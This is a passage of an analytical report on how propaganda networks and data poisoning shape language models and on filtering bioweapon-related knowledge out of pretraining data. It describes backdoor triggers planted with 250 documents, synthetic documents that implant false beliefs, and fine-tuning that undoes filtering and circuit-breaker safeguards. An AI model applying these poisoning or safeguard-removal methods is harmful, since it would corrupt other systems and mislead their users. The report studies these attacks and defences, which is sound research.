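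The scoring also differed, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it included a warning to be cautious. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, some of which may have been worse, and the critics ran their test more than a month after NewsGuard's report had publicised several of the claims as false. The critics' study is therefore a useful check on what an ordinary user sees, but not an exact replication.

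As in 2023, NewsGuard had a commercial interest, because alongside the audit it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations. In an informal retest published by UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checks.

### Data voids and live search

Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots link to Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which good sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only propaganda. All 34 answers with links to the network were about NewsGuard's claims or the obscure details, and none of the 96 answers about well-known claims had one. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim, but ten others treated the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports", which does not adequately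 warn the reader.

This explains the links well but does not explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to the network. It may have learned the claims in training, found them on another site or guessed. It often answered the same question differently on another attempt, which suggests guessing, but the test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers could have learned more by repeating the questions with search switched off.

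NewsGuard's figures have the same limitation. The chatbots it tested gave about 151 false answers, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to false Pravda stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. Because the network copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot can repeat one even if no Pravda page was in its training data or search results.

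The critics also argue that successful grooming would produce links to the network on all kinds of subjects, instead of mainly obscure ones. That seems too strong, because planted text should have the most effect where there is little other text, whether the model is trained on it or retrieves it through search. A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has yet had reason to discuss. Lawfare describes how repetition across fringe outlets can exploit such gaps, so the planting and data void explanations partly overlap. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they doubt that it is the network's strategy, because the network translates almost everything its sources publish.

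A separate study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, gives the data-void account mixed support. According to Riddle, questions about NATO or peace talks led chatbots to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees did. The institute also blames information voids, but NATO and the peace talks get plenty of reliable coverage. The volume of propaganda on a subject may therefore matter, as well as the shortage of good sources.

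The remedy depends on whether a chatbot found a claim through search or learned it in training. The operator can block a site from the chatbot's search results at once, though NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new addresses and that the original sources would remain. A claim the model has learned is harder to find and remove.

### Pravda pages in public corpora

The network can influence training only if its pages get into training corpora. DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000. The site publishes a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes them easy for a crawler to copy in bulk. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single release of two billion pages, they would have been only one page in 50,000.

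DFRLab concludes that this much propaganda will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but it could not test the prediction. Its experiment on word-for-word recall used a Llama model trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed. A researcher could now search the published training data of a newer open model for the network's web addresses, then test whether the base model repeats the network's claims.

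Whether an article gets into the archive can depend on how its web page is built. DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of their pages load the article with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive has only empty copies of them. Press releases on the same sites did not have this problem, and Llama could reproduce one, about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War, almost word for word.

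Brandizzi, who has worked on training language models, reports much larger numbers in *The Digital Poisoners*. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 web domains that he associated with the network. He counted 3,783 matching documents in 2013, 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024.

Most of these can't be propaganda from the network, which didn't exist until 2022. Brandizzi began by searching for any address that contained "pravda", and about two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have ordinary news outlets with that word in their names, such as Ukrainska Pravda, and his list may have included them. He also left out English because he lacked the computing power. In a footnote he estimates that only 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda", which would be about 53,000 documents for 2024.

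Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus made by the chip company Nvidia. He found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He takes this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda. He may be right, since C4's rules also let through well-written articles from Russian state media. But if many of the matches were ordinary newspaper articles, a good filter should have kept them.

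Deduplication should remove many of the network's pages, because its sites often post identical articles. Deduplication that compares wording would miss translations, such as a Finnish article and a Czech one that make the same claim.

### How much planted text it takes

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately planting false text in training data. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 machine-written articles. Harmful medical content in the resulting model's output rose by 4.8%, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which model had written it. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

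The increase was small, but it took only 2,000 articles to produce. For the same effect on a larger model trained on twenty times as much text, it would take 40,000 articles if the share of false text matters, but still only 2,000 if the number of false documents matters.

The number of planted documents matters for one kind of attack, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training corpus. Each document began as normal text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

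The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples.

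In this study, Souly and colleagues trained models to react to a special phrase, and users who left it out would have noticed nothing. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger. DFRLab cites the study as proof that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of a large model and adds that only complete retraining can repair the damage, but neither claim follows from these results.

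### Why a belief is harder to plant than a trigger

A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document teaches the model a different response to it. A false claim about a real subject usually has to compete with true ones. Suppose that a corpus completes some sentence falsely $n_f$ times and truly $n_t$ times. A model that only matched these frequencies would minimise its training loss by giving the false ending the probability

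$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}$$

For the trigger, $n_t$ is zero, so the probability is 1 however much clean text the developer adds. For a claim with 250 false documents and 250 true ones, the probability is one half, and it falls to 9% if a corpus ten times larger has 2,500 true documents but still only 250 false ones. The output of real models depends on more than these counts, and they often give the correct answer when their data conflict, which makes planting a belief harder still. But an invented story about an obscure official may have no true documents contradicting it, which makes it more like the trigger. Data voids can therefore exist in a training corpus as well as in search results.

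Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, provide some evidence that competing text matters. They gave existing models further training on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how many of the statements were false. When 10% of the statements were false, the models came to prefer the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. When 50% were false, they did so in 27% to 33% of cases, and when 90% or more were false, in over 55%.

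The number of false statements rose along with their share, so this result alone can't show which of the two mattered. But when every statement was false, the models' answers began to shift after about 100,000 tokens. The full run was about 1.2 million tokens, so models trained with 10% false statements also saw roughly 120,000 tokens of false text, but few of their answers changed. The true statements around the false ones seem to have limited the effect.

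### False beliefs that withstand questioning

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly training can plant a false claim in a model. They had a language model write up to 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated a false claim as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the 24 claims they tested was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

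The models usually began to treat a claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. They also used it in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Most still treated it as true when the researchers told them their training had included something false, or when another model argued against it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable.

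The models accepted claims about equally often whether the researchers attributed them to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to discount claims from obscure websites. The variety of the documents mattered more than their apparent credibility. Training on paraphrases of one text was enough for the models to repeat a claim when asked about it directly, but they applied the claim more widely after training on many different kinds of document. The Pravda network mostly copies and translates, so it produces little of this variety, but a propagandist with a chat model could produce more.

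These figures don't show how many documents would be enough in a web corpus, because half of the text in this fine-tuning supported a single false claim and no later training diluted its effect.

### Correcting a model afterwards

Tian and Rizoiu asked whether further training on the truth can undo the damage. Besides their bushfire experiment, they trained models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then tested them with a guessing game. A simple program asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and then picks the city that best fits the answers from a list of eight. A wrong pick shows how false knowledge affects a decision that depends on it.

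After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. The effect on decisions in the game was much smaller. The program picked the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with these models than with models trained on true statements.

After correction, direct comparisons understated the damage. When the researchers trained corrupted models on the true capitals, the models preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Yet the program found the right capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. With models that had the same extra training but had never seen the false statements, it found the right capital in 88.4% of games. The corrected models rarely led the program to the false capital, but their answers had become almost useless as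 clues.

This result comes from three runs of one model, in a version of the experiment where false statements replaced the true ones. In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web. With both present, accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after it, and the corrupted models did not do consistently worse than clean ones.

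A fact-checker who looked only for the false number, 183, in a model's answers about the bushfires would also have missed a misleading story. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts to give the correct number of people, 24, but still say that police had arrested them for arson, when police had charged them over fires that they allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on this version asserted arson arrests in 58.3% of their answers, almost as often as with the false number (66.7%). Models trained on posts with the correct wording never asserted arson arrests, even when the number was false.

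## Weapons knowledge removed before training: two experiments of August 2025

Very little text on the web would help anyone build a weapon, and its rarity makes it hard to filter out. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus of a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter then removes 95 harmful documents and 9,999 harmless ones, so less than 1% of what it deletes is harmful. That share is the filter's precision:

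$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

Here $p$ is the harmful share of the corpus, $r$ is the share of harmful documents the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. If one document in ten were harmful, the same classifier would have 91% precision. A classifier can therefore do very well on a test set with many harmful examples even when most of the text it removes from web data is harmless.

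The 1% of the corpus lost to false alarms wouldn't be a random sample, because a classifier for biological weapons is much more likely to flag a virology paper than a football report. If the corpus had 50,000 documents on biology and medicine, and all the false alarms came from them, the filter would delete a fifth of them while leaving five harmful documents in the corpus.

In August 2025, two research groups published experiments on whether the benefits of filtering weapons knowledge out of training data outweigh the drawbacks. Each group compared models trained on filtered text with otherwise identical models trained on unfiltered text. OpenAI had not reported such a comparison for gpt-oss.

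### A filter for 410 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to produce a model that knew little about the biology related to weapons but was otherwise normal. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion came from a mix of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions.

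The full filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. The team kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology.
2. A program searched every document for the terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
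3. A small classifier read the rest and removed those it considered risky. The team set its threshold very low, at a score of about 0.01 out of 1, so that it would miss as little as possible.

The team tested two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final mix. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the final mix, where it removed 4.96%. The team replaced those documents with ones the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on plenty of science.

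Filtering was cheap. Even running all three steps on the whole corpus would have added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist was also imprecise. On the team's test set, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were targets. Target documents made up more than a third of that test set, so precision on the web, where they are rarer, was presumably far lower. The strong filter removed about 35 million web documents, and the researchers acknowledge that many were probably false alarms. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software.

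### Repairing the test

The team tested the models' knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test. Researchers can publish the test because it covers knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%.

The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other models scored between 50% and 55% when given the possible answers without the questions. A filtered model could therefore look knowledgeable just because it was good at taking tests.

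The team made two better versions of the test. The first dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question itself, which left 868. The second never showed the model a list of choices. A program measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

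| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Without a list of choices | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad exam | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had no list of choices, but still scored 9 or 10 points above chance when they had one. Some of that margin may be real knowledge, and some may come from test-taking tricks that the repair did not remove.

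The general scores hardly fell. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so that average isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

The filter had also removed some practice questions about biology, which could have left the filtered models less practiced at exam questions. To check this, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model nearly 99,000 more practice questions. Both models' WMDP scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

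### How well the ignorance lasts

An open-weight model needs safeguards that survive further training. Earlier methods for suppressing knowledge after pre-training usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its filtered models on the kind of papers the filter was built to catch, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The models' WMDP scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model.

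The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before any fine-tuning, but its effect disappeared quickly once the researchers fine-tuned the model, even when they used only Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

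EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* describes the protection from filtering as resistance rather than robustness. The researchers don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data, but they hope resistance is enough against people with little data.

That hope depends on data being scarce, because computing power is easy to get. The longest attacks used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether getting the data is a real obstacle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still counts filtering among the most durable defences available, though incomplete.

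### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtering did much less to stop a model from using text in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They evidently had enough general reading ability and background knowledge to understand it.

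Circuit breaking did help here, and combining it with filtering protected the models against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But all of the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and put the text in the prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model. But in some of the trials described earlier, people with a recent model did much better on written tasks than people with only the internet, which weakens that argument.

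The team also tried to replace missing knowledge with false knowledge. It had a language model rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and the models often scored higher on WMDP afterwards. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to guess better. The errors also didn't form a consistent story, unlike the false claims that Slocum and colleagues later planted successfully.

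### Anthropic's filter

A week after the *Deep Ignorance* paper came out, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, described an experiment at Anthropic with a filter for all CBRN weapons. They tried six ways of scoring a document:

- A small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.
- A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules for what counts as harmful.
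- A comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on CBRN text. If the specialist predicts a document much better, the document is probably about CBRN weapons.
- The same comparison with a specialist that has harmful documents in its prompt instead.
- A very fast statistical classifier based on single words and pairs of words.
- A count of names from a list of sensitive CBRN terms, relative to the document's length.

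The team compared most of these by their F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Claude with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned small model scored 0.94. These scores are a poor guide to precision on the web. The test documents were written by Claude models answering either weapons-related questions or harmless science questions. If half of the documents were harmful and the small model had a precision and recall of 94%, it would wrongly flag 6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would delete about 60,000 harmless documents along with 94 harmful ones from the imaginary corpus at the start of this section. A developer can avoid many of these mistaken deletions by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful documents.

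The next step showed that these scores could be misleading. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers had the small model flag documents and Claude check only those. Models trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the CBRN test than a model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues think real web pages may differ too much from the artificial test documents. They discovered the problem only after training the models, which illustrates a complaint in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that such experiments can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

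The small model alone worked better, and adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results. With the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

### Why 2.9 points is a 33% reduction

Anthropic reported this result as a 33% reduction. A model that knows nothing should still get 25% of four-choice questions right, so the team counted only accuracy above that level. The filtered model kept about two thirds of it:

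$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

This is a reasonable way to calculate it, since dividing by the full 33.7% would give the model credit for lucky guesses. But the absolute change is only 2.9 points. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, the filter reduced the share it knows from about 11.6% to 7.7%. The percentage reduction is also uncertain because it compares two small differences. Anthropic gives a margin of 0.4 points for each score, and at the extremes of those margins the reduction would be 25% or 41%.

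The unfiltered model had very little knowledge to begin with. Its overall score was 33.7%, which is lower than the score from always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions in WMDP. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can remove some of a weak model's knowledge, but not how much it would remove from a strong model.

By the same formula, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a reduction of 42% to 50% on the questions that remained after the repair. When the models saw no list of choices, the weak filter achieved a reduction of about 84%, and the strong filter left the models scoring no better than chance. One likely reason these effects were larger than Anthropic's is that O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, while Anthropic's team picked a threshold that spared harmless knowledge. Anthropic's team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what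 the filter had removed.

### Knowledge and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on toxic text, in which models that had seen more harmful text were sometimes easier to make safe. To reconcile them, *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, because a model can learn it only from a small part of the corpus, but works badly on tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request, because these need no precise information. A model can insult people using words it learned from novels and news reports, and it may need examples of abuse to learn what to avoid.

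The team tested part of this on two small models by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained only on text filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a series of bad examples in the prompt. These results fit the hypothesis, but the two teams' filters differed in many ways besides whether they targeted knowledge or tendencies.

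The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, makes a slightly different distinction, concluding from existing studies that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering out entire scientific fields has produced lasting safeguards, while filtering out niche scientific topics has not. A niche topic is still precise knowledge, so under the original hypothesis filtering should have worked there too.

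A possible explanation is that a model can work out much of a narrow topic from related topics. If a developer removes every paper on one virus but keeps those on its close relatives, the model may infer much of what is missing. Removing papers on the whole virus family would prevent this but would also remove much more legitimate biology. If filtering works because it is broad, making it more effective will tend to remove more legitimate knowledge too.

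The effectiveness of filtering also depends on the details of the filter. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, and note that developers rarely publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to find out why.

### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to filter more precisely by working on single tokens. When a long, useful article has one dangerous paragraph, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article.

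Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted a model that knew little medicine but still knew biology. To label the medical tokens in a sample of text, they used a tool that finds interpretable features inside a language model. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

They tested two ways of filtering a token. With masking, the model still reads the medical words but gets no training in predicting them. The usual loss becomes

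$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With removal, a neutral placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. Removal hides the information more completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The results supported both researchers' predictions about precision. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. It also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

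On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects hardly changed. Their answers to ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Other answers were fluent but false. A model may still give false answers about a subject that its developer filtered out of the training data, so the developer also needs to train it to decline questions about that subject.

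### Teaching refusal to an ignorant model

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. This is a good test of the knowledge hypothesis. If a model had to understand medicine to recognise a medical question, filtering out medical text would make refusals harder to teach, as filtering out toxic text seems to.

The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, but it did not refuse noticeably more of the ordinary questions. The researchers suggest this model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But most words in toxic text also appear in harmless text, so a model has to judge how a writer is using them. This difference supports the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

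But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Both experiments of August 2025 filtered whole documents, so their models might have the same problem, but neither team tested for it. The token method is also limited, because the filtered models were poor at telling one medical speciality from another. A developer who removed several dangerous subjects could probably teach the model to refuse all of them, but not to treat each one differently.

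### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to undo each safeguard. In their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading post-training method for making a model "unlearn" a subject, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* found a far larger advantage for document filtering over other post-training methods.

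*DETER* (2026), which also used medicine as a stand-in, had an even less encouraging result. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The paper's own method adds pre-training steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. With these steps, recovery took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the number used in pre-training.

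The choice of measure may explain part of the gap between these results and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical text, as did *DETER*. Much of that ability comes from knowing vocabulary and style, which a model can probably learn quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, each of which a model has to learn from some source. Knowledge of facts is the better measure of whether a model could give someone working instructions. Still, the results differ so much that a developer should test a filtered model with several kinds of fine-tuning before relying on its ignorance.

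Protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, give another reason for caution. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training could reverse the effects of filtering at relatively low cost.

### The cost to legitimate biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering barely changed the general scores, but those tests would not measure much of what biologists might lose. The filter removed documents such as a review of infections and Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an article on why the body rejects lung transplants. A model can do well in school biology without having read any of these, but a doctor or vaccine researcher using it would be more likely to notice the gap.

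Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and biology dropped most when they made their filter too aggressive. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering slightly lowered the score in biology, a subject they wanted to keep.

More accurate classifiers would help, but they are hard to build. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting far more text and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. That takes more computation, and the strictest filters still made their models worse at everything.

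A filtered model can still read text in its prompt, so a developer could serve trusted users without training a second, fuller model. EleutherAI suggests connecting the filtered model to a library of dual-use papers that only approved researchers can search. This works only if the developer itself runs the model.

### Stand-in tests and small models

WMDP measures knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge itself. A model that scores at chance could still help an attacker plan, find suppliers or work out why an experiment failed. A high-scoring model may also be of little use in a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's blocklist from a set of papers that included some on which WMDP's questions were based. The filter may therefore have removed knowledge covered by the test more thoroughly than other knowledge an attacker could use.

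All the models were small by current standards. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8% on the full biology test, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text. Gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* model.

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models got larger. But they warn that the trend might reverse, because very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering.

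In the invented example, if five harmful documents per million got through the filter, a corpus of 410 million documents would contain about 2,000 of them. Souly and colleagues used only 250 documents to teach models of every size they tested to react to a trigger phrase. Weapons knowledge is much more complicated than a trigger, and nobody has shown that so few documents can teach it. If they could, removing 95% of the harmful text would not be enough to keep a model from learning it.

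### Agents that can look things up

Chat models in 2025 often answered from memory. Many models now work as agents that search the web, read papers and run programs for hours, and they may be able to fetch what the filter removed. The experiment with abstracts in the prompt is therefore more relevant now than it was at the time.

A model that knows enough general biology could also, in principle, work out some of the removed facts, since people discovered them once. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved.

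Rathi and Radford partly answer both problems. A model that doesn't already know a subject will have to reason about it at length, which gives the developer's monitoring system more text in which to spot a dangerous request. But a monitor that can reliably stop an agent from using what it finds could probably also stop it from using what it remembers. Filtering then adds a second layer of protection in case the monitor fails, and the developer has to decide whether that protection is worth the model's lost knowledge of biology.

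The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, since whoever downloads one can switch the monitor off. The remaining protection is then whatever disadvantage a model without weapons knowledge has when it searches for answers. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, though they know of no direct test in large models.
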